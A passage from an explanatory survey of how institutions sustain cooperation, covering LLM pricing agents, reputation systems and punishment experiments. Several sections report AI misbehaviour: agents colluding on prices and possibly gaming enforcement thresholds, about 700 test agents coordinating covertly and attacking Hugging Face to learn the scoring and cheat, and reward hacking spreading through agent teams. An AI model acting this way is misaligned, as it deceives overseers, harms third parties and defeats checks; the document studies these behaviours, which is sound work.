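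Whether pricing programs collude also depends on the algorithm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning, and reports that Q-learning programs do not collude if they keep experimenting enough. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a simulation in which a more capable learner exploited a Q-learning program instead of colluding with it. The doubt about real-world use applies less to language models, which companies have begun to use for pricing. Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with the newer GPT-5.2 and again found high prices. They also found high prices when they paired different kinds of algorithm, made the firms unequal or added noise.

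Another objection is that high prices are not necessarily collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reserves the narrow sense of the word for cases where several firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices up. A program that has never learned to undercut its rivals will also charge too much, but it isn't cooperating, and a better program would take its customers. Calvano and colleagues tested for the difference by cutting one program's price, and the other programs retaliated. The evidence for GPT-4 is weaker, because Fish and colleagues only measured responses to prices the agents chose themselves. But if the high prices came only from a failure to discover undercutting, a much more capable model should have failed less often.

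### Rules to keep agents competing

Pricing agents like these need an institution to keep them competing, and existing law may not provide one. Bans on price agreements usually still allow a firm to keep its price high because it expects others to do the same. If two programs keep prices high without an agreement, a prosecutor may therefore have no case.

A United States Senate bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2024, proposed to fill this gap with an audit tool for law enforcement and a ban on pricing algorithms that facilitate collusion by using competitors' non-public data, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024). The ban would not have covered agents like those that Fish and colleagues tested, because those agents saw only their rival's public prices. Regulating the agents' instructions would also be difficult,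 because a harmless-looking reminder about profitability can raise prices. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* suggests building a penalty into the Q-learning formula itself, but the right size of penalty depends on the market.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested an institution that responds only to what agents do, regardless of their instructions or intentions. The test used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms could each make two goods. In an earlier study of this market, LLM agents often divided it between them, each making mainly the good it could produce more cheaply.

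That study's figures show why this is tempting. Each of two firms can make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and each firm's cheap good is its rival's expensive one. The price of each good is 100 minus half its total output. When the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheap good and 27 of the other, and earns 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheap good, it produces 60 units and earns 1,800. If one firm then also made 20 units of its rival's good, it would gain 200 and its rival would lose 600.

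Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared agents under three conditions. Some had no rules, and others had a written ban on collusion in their prompts. The rest played under a "governance graph", a published rulebook that lists the states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the evidence that moves it from one to another. Software checked the output figures for signs of collusion and applied the rulebook automatically. Fines ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and a firm could earn back its good standing.

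For a selfish agent, such a rule deters collusion if

chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ extra profit from collusion.

In the example, collusion adds 356 per round, and a fine of 35% on 1,800 comes to 630. The chance of a fine therefore has to be at least 56% for the expected fine to offset the gain.

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six pairings, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) based on how far the firms had specialised and how concentrated the market for each good had become.

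| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had little reliable effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored worse with it (3.60) than without any rules (2.93). Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings, but the threat of it was rarely enough. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

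These results probably overstate how well the institution worked, because it punished firms for much the same patterns that the researchers used to measure success. An agent could have learned to stay just below the thresholds or to collude in a way neither measure captured, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage agents to game them. The agents under enforcement also received a notice every round that explained their status and how to improve it, so the sanctions may not account for the whole effect.

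### Agents that shared a goal

Pricing agents have opposed interests, since each could gain by taking the other's customers. It is less clear that this was true of the agents that cooperated without anyone planning it in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it.

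Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they shared the goal of finding a general way to get a passing score. One agent's success took nothing away from another's, so in that respect they were more like a team than like two sellers. Free riding was still possible, because a trick that one agent found would help everyone, while looking for it took effort and was sometimes risky. METR did not notice agents free riding and found explicit trades only rarely. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others.

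Such a sacrifice may require little concern for others. In an invented example, an agent gives up a 5% chance of passing to raise the chances of 700 others by 0.1 percentage points each. It loses 0.05 expected passes, and the others gain 0.7 in total. A purely selfish agent would refuse, but one that valued another's pass at 8% of its own would accept. The agents that recruited volunteers for these experiments often looked for others that had little left to lose, which made the sacrifice even smaller.

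METR also classified the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest. In 97 cases it found an interest in how the scoring worked, and in 21 it found a wish to help or repay others. If that reasoning is a fair guide, most of these agents had a reason of their own to take part, and some also cared about the group. To the extent that they all cared about the group's success, there was no dilemma to overcome, and we can learn little from the incident about whether rivals need institutions. Most of the activity came from copies of a single model, which may have made a shared aim more likely.

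Even so, the agents soon developed some institutions. They assigned tasks and let each other put a hold on shared resources or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages to prove who had written them. These arrangements worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step and went ahead after allowing about 40 seconds for objections. Even a group that agrees on its goal evidently needs ways to keep its members from interfering with each other.

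The agents that took part were not a random sample either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. This may also explain why there is no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. In a Google DeepMind study published in September 2026, about 24% of the agents in a group did object when cheating spread, according to the technology site tbreak. They warned their peers, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks, but they could not enforce anything, and the cheating continued.

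### How cheating spreads

Cheating can spread through a group without any member sacrificing anything for the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents to report faulty tests and forbade them to write code that merely tricked the test. In most of the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

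Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Cheating also carried over within a conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record.

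Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three more rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent. The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

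An agent that copies a cheat helps itself but not its teammates, so copying isn't cooperation. It looks more like Nash's mass action, in which players drift towards whatever has succeeded. The institution in charge made matters worse, because its automatic check marked cheats as accepted, which showed other agents that cheating worked. Better checking only partly solved the problem. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated. Rejecting a cheat may discourage agents from copying it, but they can still see how it was done.

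### Cooperation between similar agents

Two copies of the same model might cooperate for a different reason, even if each has its own goal and they will never meet again. If A and B reason alike, A can expect B to make whatever choice A makes. Suppose both plan to cooperate in a single round of the running example, and A considers defecting. If B would make the same switch with probability *b*, A expects

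*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*,

compared with 2 for cooperating. Defecting is worse when *b* is above 1/2. If both plan to defect instead, a switch to cooperating yields 2*b* on average, which beats the 1 from mutual defection when *b* is above 1/2.

This argument is controversial. It works under evidential decision theory, in which an act is judged by what it indicates about the world, but not under causal decision theory, in which only the act's effects count. A's choice doesn't cause B's, so under causal decision theory A should defect however similar A and B are.

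Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models respond to such reasoning in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and had it play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at a score of 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change occurring by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but it never cooperated at 100%.

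The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated largely because they thought it would benefit themselves. They did so without contracts, repetition or punishment, which is a counterexample to the claim that selfish players need an institution to cooperate. But their reasoning works only if the score predicts the other player's choice, and Kundu and colleagues found that the models paid little attention to whether it did. It made almost no difference whether the score supposedly came from a test of decision-making or a questionnaire about everyday interests. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores based on random coin tosses. Some models cooperated when told only that a score existed, not what it was.

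The models also overrated how alike they were. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity scores from the models' answers to very hard exam questions, the answers differed so much that the models nearly always defected and earned an average of 1.02. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they gave much higher scores and earned 1.62. The mistake raised their earnings only because their partners made it too. A player that always defected could exploit the same mistake by presenting a false score, and would get 3 while its partner got 0. An agent can safely rely on similarity only if someone has measured it in comparable situations and the agent has good reason to believe the result.

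## Reputation and shared information

Most parties that deal with each other are neither copies nor regular partners. A buyer may use a seller once, and an AI agent that books a hotel room may never contact that hotel again, so a party that gets cheated often has no later chance to retaliate. Cooperating can still be in a party's interest if others would hear that it cheated and refuse to help it. In this arrangement, called indirect reciprocity, A helps B, and someone else later helps A because of it. No two parties need a long relationship, but somebody has to record what each party does, pass the information on and judge it.

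### How often others must know the record

Suppose that one player, the donor, can give up 1 so that another player, the recipient, gains 2. Players take turns in both roles and never meet the same partner twice. (If two players each decided whether to help the other, their payoffs would be those in the running example minus 1.) Everyone helps unless they know that the recipient has refused to help others. A donor knows the recipient's record with probability *q*.

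Write *c* for the cost of helping and *b* for the benefit. Over one turn in each role, someone who always helps gains *b* − *c*. Someone who never helps pays nothing, but receives help only from donors who don't know the record, which is worth (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Helping is better when

*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

According to Nowak and Sigmund's *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (2005), when a donor gives up 1 to provide a recipient with 2, reputation can sustain cooperation only if donors know the recipient's record more than half the time. If they know it three quarters of the time, a helper gains 1 and a cheat gains 0.5. If they know it a quarter of the time, the helper still gains 1 but the cheat gains 1.5.

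People respond to records of past behavior. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an early experiment in which groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms. Each student saw whom another had helped or refused, then chose whether to give up 2 francs so that the other would receive 4. In experiments of this kind, Nowak and Sigmund report, players with better records receive more, and many players are over twice as likely to give if others will hear about it. Some give even when nobody will hear about it, so reputation isn't their only motive.

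### Why a bare record misleads

Suppose B has often refused to help honest players, and A therefore refuses to help B. If the record lists only who helped and who refused, A looks like a cheat too. A could protect its record by helping B, but then B goes unpunished.

In the running example, let *R* be the future payoff that a player loses by having one more defection on its record. Defecting against an honest partner gains the player 1, so it cooperates with honest partners only if *R* is at least 1. Cooperating with a cheat loses it 1, so it defects against cheats only if *R* is at most 1. Both conditions hold only if *R* is exactly 1. If the gain from exploiting an honest partner were larger than the loss from cooperating with a cheat, no value of *R* would work. If it were smaller, some values would, but Wolitzky reports that mistakes can still make such cooperation unravel.

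One solution is a shared rule for judging players' records that accounts for whom they refused to cooperate with. The table compares three rules, including the simple one that causes the problem. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) proposed the last one.

| What the donor did | Scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good player | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good player | Bad | Bad | Bad |
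| Helped a bad player | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad player | Bad | Good, if the donor was good before | Good |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa checked all 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging and a rule for acting, in a model where every player has either a good or a bad reputation. Nowak and Sigmund recount that only eight combinations kept cooperation going and resisted every rival strategy. In all eight, a good player who refuses to help a bad one keeps their good reputation. The judging rules in these eight include standing and stern judging, but not scoring.

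These rules require much more information. To judge whether A was right to refuse B, an observer has to know B's reputation, which depends on how B treated earlier partners and what their reputations were. Observers also have to agree. If C never heard about B's cheating, C will think badly of A for refusing B and will refuse A in turn. Observers who think well of A will then think badly of C. Nowak and Sigmund note that such differences of opinion, combined with errors of perception, can undermine cooperation. A single published record would prevent these differences if everyone trusted whoever kept it.

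Walking away is a simpler solution where the game allows it. A player who expects an honest partner has no reason to walk away, so observers don't mistake walking away for cheating. Wolitzky reports that even a bare record can then support cooperation. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) found that scoring led to cycles of cooperation and defection when players were paired at random, but to almost complete cooperation when donors chose whom to help. A market where buyers can pass over a seller may therefore need less detailed records than a group whose members have to work together.

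### What a community has to know

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that in principle a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened to them. Each member cooperates until someone cheats them, then defects against everybody. Defection spreads from the first victim to others until it reaches the person who started it.

This punishment takes time to spread, because the number of defectors can at most double each round. It takes at least 10 rounds to reach 1,000 people and at least 20 to reach a million. So it might deter patient players even in a large community, but it falls mostly on the innocent.

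A few people who always defect are enough to ruin the scheme. If each person has a 1% chance of being one of them, the chance that a community of 1,000 has none is about 1 in 23,000. Cooperation will almost certainly collapse whatever anyone else does, so nobody gains by cooperating. Wolitzky describes a proof that, for any fixed share of such people, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous population are close to those of universal defection, however patient its members are. Recognising partners doesn't solve the problem if each pair meets too rarely.

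Kandori's second result assumes that players have better information. In the version that Nowak and Sigmund describe, each player carries a label showing how many more rounds others should refuse to help that player. A donor needs to look only at the two players' labels, and the community recovers from mistakes because punishment ends after a fixed number of rounds. But Nowak and Sigmund say this system seems to need an institution that can guarantee honest labeling.

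Gossip lies between these two extremes. Two people who meet can exchange opinions about everyone they know, which tells them far more than the outcome of one deal would. Wolitzky reports that, in theory, this is enough to restore cooperation under fairly mild conditions, and that gossip seems to work roughly this way in real communities.

### Medieval merchants and their judges

The Maghribi traders, who shared news of dishonest agents by letter, are the best-known historical case. Avner Greif's evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded papers in a synagogue. In one example from the 1050s, traders accused an agent in Jerusalem of embezzlement. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the victim. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, cite the traders as a prominent example of community enforcement.

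Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012), using the same documents, argued that none of Greif's examples shows a closed coalition that punished cheats collectively, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They accepted that some merchants belonged to a looser network in which reputation mattered. Greif replied that they had misread key documents, and that many of the legal actions they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade. Both sides give reputation some role but disagree about whether the traders also relied on courts. This makes the Maghribi traders doubtful evidence that reputation can work alone.

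Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990) asked how reputation could work at the medieval fairs of Champagne, where many merchants were strangers. In their model, a private judge keeps a list of merchants who have failed to pay damages. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge to check whether the other is on the list. A cheated merchant can pay for a hearing only if they made that check. The judge can award damages but has no police to collect them.

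Suppose two merchants play one round of the running example, a check costs each of them 0.1, and a hearing costs the victim 0.5. If A cheats, A gets 3 and B gets 0 before these costs. The judge then awards B damages of 2.5, which leaves B with 2 after the hearing, as if A had been honest, and A with only 0.5. If A doesn't pay, later partners will learn of it from the judge and defect, and A will get 1 per round instead of 1.9. When δ is 0.75, a merchant plays three more rounds on average, so not paying would cost A 2.7, more than the 2.5 in damages.

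Everyone involved gains from doing their part. Merchants check the list because they otherwise have no claim if someone cheats them, victims complain because the damages exceed the cost of the hearing, cheats pay damages to protect their future trade, and the judge earns a living by selling information. The judge doesn't need to keep a full history of anyone. However, the judge must not accept or demand money to keep a name off the list. The prospect of future fees might be enough to prevent this, if merchants would find out and stop paying the judge.

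It is doubtful that the fairs worked this way. In a separate 2012 article on Champagne, Edwards and Ogilvie found that public courts enforced contracts there and that the fairs depended heavily on the policies of local rulers. The model shows how reputation could replace the police, but it is weak evidence that reputation did so at the fairs.

### Ratings and cheap new names

Online markets offer better measurements. Paul Resnick and colleagues (2006) had an established eBay seller sell matched batches of old postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more under his usual name.

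That premium could deter some cheating. A seller who keeps the money for an item without sending it gains at most about the item's price. If the seller lost the whole premium as a result, the loss would outweigh the gain only after 13 later sales of similar value. But in a smaller test with new sellers, Resnick and colleagues found that one or two negative ratings had no effect on what buyers would pay.

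Ratings also have to be honest. When buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other, a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. Wolitzky cites a study of sales in 2006 and 2007 that found strong evidence of such retaliation. In 2008 eBay changed the system so that only sellers received ratings, probably for this reason.

A cheat may also start again under another name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick (2001) studied this problem, which they called cheap pseudonyms. If a group treats newcomers as well as established members, a bad record has no consequences, because a cheat can return as a newcomer. The group must therefore treat newcomers worse, including the honest ones.

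In the running example, suppose newcomers are expected to cooperate in their first round, while established players may defect against them with probability *x*. A newcomer then gets 2*x* less on average than an established player. Ignoring what established players occasionally gain from newcomers, cheating and returning under a new name doesn't pay if

δ × 2*x* ≥ 1.

When δ is 0.75, *x* must be at least 2/3. An honest newcomer then loses about 1.33 of the 8 it could otherwise expect. Friedman and Resnick showed that when players sometimes make mistakes, names that are easy to replace limit how well the group can do, however patient its members are. As a remedy, they suggested letting each person have only one name in a given setting. An intermediary could guarantee this without revealing who the person is.

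### Identifying AI agents

The problem is worse for AI agents, because an operator can rename an agent with almost no effort or run thousands of copies that vouch for each other. The operator can also keep the name and change the model or instructions behind it, so that a good record belongs to an agent that no longer exists.

A record deters cheating only if it identifies the right party, and this affects the condition *q* > *c*/*b*. Suppose 80% of an agent's partners look up its record, but they can connect only 60% of past cheating with the agent or its operator. Partners then refuse a cheat 48% of the time, just under the 50% required when the recipient of help gains twice what the helper gives up.

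*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tools that could help. An agent ID would identify a particular running copy of an agent, with cryptographic protection against forgery. A certificate would attest to a property of the agent, such as the tools it can use. Identity binding would link the agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for it. Binding matters most for reputation, because operators can't replace themselves as easily as they replace agents. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and disclose it only when necessary.

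Certificates can mislead, however. Chan and colleagues recount that a company then called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others. An agent's certificate could also go out of date if the operator changed the agent without disclosing it. To guard against this, the certificate would have to lapse after any important change, and Chan and colleagues leave open when certifiers should revoke one.

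The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how little of this existed. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face detected the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own test. It became clear whose agents were responsible only when the two investigations connected, because nothing in the traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to find out. The paper proposes a protocol that would let a victim ask the company behind an agent to trace and deal with it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a cryptographic link between an agent's identity and the identifiers people already use online.

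The Cooperative AI Foundation's course page *Cooperative Infrastructure* points out that agents could use a central register of IDs to avoid partners with a bad history or no verifiable ID. The register itself wouldn't have to punish anyone, much as in the law merchant model, where a central judge supplied the information and the merchants did the punishing. But Chan and colleagues warn that IDs could reduce anonymity, which protects whistleblowers among others, and help attackers pick out valuable targets. IDs also do little good until many parties recognise them.

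Frontier developers are few and well known, and can't easily escape a bad record by changing their names. But their rivals lack reliable information to put on that record, especially about hidden training runs.

### Reputation among language models

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early test of whether language models can develop indirect reciprocity. Twelve agents, all based on the same model, took turns as donor and recipient, and no two met again. A donor could give any amount, and the recipient got twice as much. Donors saw what the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

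Cooperation declined in all five runs with GPT-4o but grew in three of the five with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group starting below some threshold can't recover, though five runs are few. When donors could see only the recipient's last gift, cooperation grew less with Claude and no longer grew with Gemini 1.5 Flash, where the increase had already been weaker. This fits the theory that a record of only a player's own actions is less useful than one that also shows how the player's partners behaved.

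However, selection may not have caused the growth. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, so the model may have tended to write generous strategies anyway. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this objection and, to address it, adds a condition without selection to its own experiment.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested gossip more directly. Only the recipient saw what a donor did, but the recipient could then send a public message about it, ranging in tone from praise to harsh criticism. The agents were instructed to maximise their own long-term payoff. The table shows how often agents helped when the game had no fixed end, for the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models.

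| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

The last two varied widely between runs. When the number of rounds was known in advance, these models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as backward reasoning from the last round predicts. They seem to have cooperated because it benefited them, much like the experienced players in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data.

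The content of the messages mattered too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a 1 or a 0 without telling the agents which meant good, cooperation fell sharply. Even when the agents knew, several models did worse than with full messages. In tests of false gossip, two agents always defected, praised each other and slandered the rest. They still earned less than the honest agents in most tests, because the honest agents compared the gossip with their own experience. That defence would probably be weaker in a large market, where an agent has no experience of most of the others. Sending a message was also free, whereas real victims may not bother to report.

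Language models might also serve as judges of other agents' reputations. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three in which each member decides whether to contribute to a shared pool. A member can't refuse to help just one of the others, so the rules for pairs don't carry over directly. The rules that best sustained cooperation required players with good reputations to contribute when both others had good reputations, but not when exactly one had a bad reputation. Some of these rules made it too hard for players to recover from a bad reputation. Under those rules, once enough players had bad reputations, almost everyone ended up with one and cooperation stopped.

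Wei and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players' choices in this game. With only basic information, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in nearly every situation, which is close to simple scoring. They approved of punishment more often when the prompt included the principles for pairs or stated that the aim was to resist free riders. Even then, they usually condemned a good player who withheld because one of the other two was bad. Neither prompt included the rule for groups, so it is unclear whether the models could have applied it if told to.

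## Punishment, monitoring and who pays for them

Refusing to deal with a cheat often saves the refuser money, which is one reason reputation can work without a paid enforcer. Most other punishments require someone to inspect, collect fines and perhaps face retaliation, and a selfish party would rather leave that to others.

### How large a penalty has to be

The condition for deterring collusion among pricing agents applies to cheating in general. With a gain of *g*, a chance of detection of *q* and a penalty of *F*, cheating doesn't pay if

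*qF* > *g*.

In the running example, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1. If the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty must be above 4 to deter defection. If a detected defector must also hand back the gain, a further penalty above 3 is enough.

Rare inspections with heavy fines can deter as well as frequent inspections with light ones, and they cost less, as the economist Gary Becker pointed out about crime in 1968. But inspections can't be too rare, because a fine only works up to the amount a party can pay. If a party can pay at most 2, the chance of detection has to be above one half to deter it.

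Heavy fines also make mistakes expensive. If inspectors wrongly punish honest parties with probability *m*, the condition becomes

(*q* − *m*)*F* > *g*.

If a cheat is penalized with probability *q* = 25% and an honest party with probability *m* = 5%, the penalty has to be above 5 to deter cheating, which means an honest party loses more than 0.25 per round on average. If honest parties are as likely to be penalized as cheats, no penalty deters cheating.

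Inspectors have incentives too. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1 and catching a cheat earns it 5. If everyone complied, the inspector would stop checking, and parties would gain from cheating again. In equilibrium, parties cheat one time in five, just often enough for the inspector to break even on each inspection. Doubling the fine for cheating then halves the number of inspections and leaves the amount of cheating unchanged. To reduce cheating, someone has to pay the inspector more per catch or hold it to a fixed inspection schedule.

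### Punishment as a public good

Experimenters usually study this problem with a public goods game. In a common version, four people each get 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every member, so it earns the group 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it. Each person ends up with 32 tokens if all four give everything, and 20 if nobody gives anything. Someone who gives nothing while the other three give everything ends up with 44.

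Now suppose that members can punish each other after seeing the contributions, and that each token spent on punishment takes 3 from its target. The free rider gained 12 tokens, so the others must spend 4 to cancel the gain. If the free rider then contributes 20 in the next round, each of the others earns 8 more. A member who paid for all the punishment would therefore gain 4 tokens, but would gain 8 if someone else had paid. Leaving others to pay for punishment is called second-order free riding. If the group is about to break up, punishment can't raise later contributions, so a selfish member won't punish.

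The group could also fine members who fail to punish, but then someone has to pay the cost of imposing those fines. Punishment costs less if cheating becomes rare, because a member who is willing to punish pays only when somebody cheats. A fund that members pay into beforehand, as taxpayers do for a police force, costs the same whether or not anyone cheats. In an experiment that compared the two, such funds became established only when they also punished people who hadn't paid in.

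Toshio Yamagishi (1986) tested whether people would finance such a fund. Members of four-person groups could give money to each other and pay into a fund used to fine whoever had given least. Many paid into the fund, especially those who had little trust in others, although selfish players would have paid nothing. Cooperation rose when the fines were large relative to the money in the fund.

### Agreements with and without fines

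Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared promises, fines and the two together. In each round, eight people divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, whose return fell as the group put more into it. According to Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, the group earned most if it put 36 tokens into the resource, but selfish players would together put in 64.

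The table shows results from Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* for groups whose members had 25 tokens each. Earnings are a percentage of the maximum available from managing the resource well.

| What the group could do | Earnings | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| Only invest | −3% | – |
| Fine each other | 39% before costs | – |
| Talk before each round | 62% | 13% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% before costs, 69% after | – |
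| Agree on a plan and choose its own fines | 93% | 4% |
| Had that option but reached no agreement | 56% | 42% |

Fines without talk raised earnings, but the cost of imposing and paying them wiped out the gain. Some people who had been fined also took revenge on low investors, whom they suspected of fining them. Talk without fines worked much better, even though promises weren't binding and nobody could see who broke them. When members had only 10 tokens each, and so could do less damage, talk alone brought earnings close to 100% of the maximum.

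The groups that chose their own fines did best, but only four of the six groups given this option reached an agreement, and those four may have been more cooperative to begin with. Ostrom also points out that designing rules is a second-level dilemma, because everyone benefits from good rules whether or not they helped write them.

### Paying to punish strangers

The people in those experiments stayed in the same groups, so punishing someone could pay off later. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tried to remove this motive. People played the four-person game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some kept the same partners, while others changed groups at random each round. Cutting someone's earnings by 10% cost the punisher 1 token, and taking all of them cost 30.

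| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with the same group, 82.5% of people gave all 20 tokens when punishment was possible, whereas 53% gave nothing when it wasn't. People lost more the further their contribution fell below the others' average, and those who gave at least 14 tokens less than that average lost about two thirds of their earnings for the round.

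In a second study, *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter made sure that no two participants met twice. People still paid to punish, and contributions still rose. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders. If they are right, the second-order problem is smaller for people than the theory predicts, because some people want to punish. A company or an AI agent may have no such motive, and might then need another reason to punish.

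### Choosing a group that punishes

These experimenters imposed the option to punish, whereas Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would choose it. In each of 30 rounds, 12 people chose between two groups and played a public goods game with the other members of their group. Every member of both groups got 20 tokens to use in the game and another 20 afterwards. In one group, members could spend the second 20 on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent added 1 to someone's earnings as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment.

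Most people avoided the sanctioning group at first, but by the last round 93% had joined it. Its members then gave an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the maximum of 52 possible without rewards. Members of the other group gave 3.2 and earned 41.9. Henrich (2006), commenting on the experiment, connected it with a broader process in which competition between groups can spread institutions that support cooperation, because people copy or join groups that are doing well.

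The original study had only 84 participants. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka et al., 2023) repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results met all the criteria for a successful replication in five of them. In Oxford, only 64% of people ended up in the sanctioning group, and in Oxford and Warsaw, members of that group didn't earn significantly more than the others.

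Both studies offered people a ready-made institution. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let players create one, and showed that selfish players might agree to an institution that covers only some of them. Suppose that three of the four people in Fehr and Gächter's game bind themselves to give everything. Each gets 24, more than the 20 they would get if nobody gave, but the outsider gets 44. The same advantage of staying out keeps self-enforcing treaties small. In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, people often formed institutions but tended to reject those that let someone benefit without contributing.

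### When punishment does harm

The results so far come mostly from Western Europe and the United States. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the four-person game with 1,120 students in 16 cities around the world. Everywhere, people punished those who gave less than they did. In some cities, such as Muscat and Athens, they also often punished those who gave as much or more, which was rare in Boston and Melbourne.

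Revenge may partly explain why people punish contributors, since those who had just lost tokens to punishment were more likely to do it in the next round. Punishing contributors also weakens the deterrent, as the formula with mistaken fines suggests. A free rider in this game gains 12 tokens, so if free riders lose 15 to punishment but contributors lose 5, free riding still leaves a player 2 tokens better off. Average contributions with punishment were lower in cities where people punished contributors more, and ranged from 29% to 90% of the tokens across cities.

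Students punished contributors more often in countries where the rule of law and norms against things like tax evasion were weak. This is only a correlation, and students in one city may not represent their country. But it is evidence against relying on people to punish each other where formal institutions fail, because such punishment seems to work worst there.

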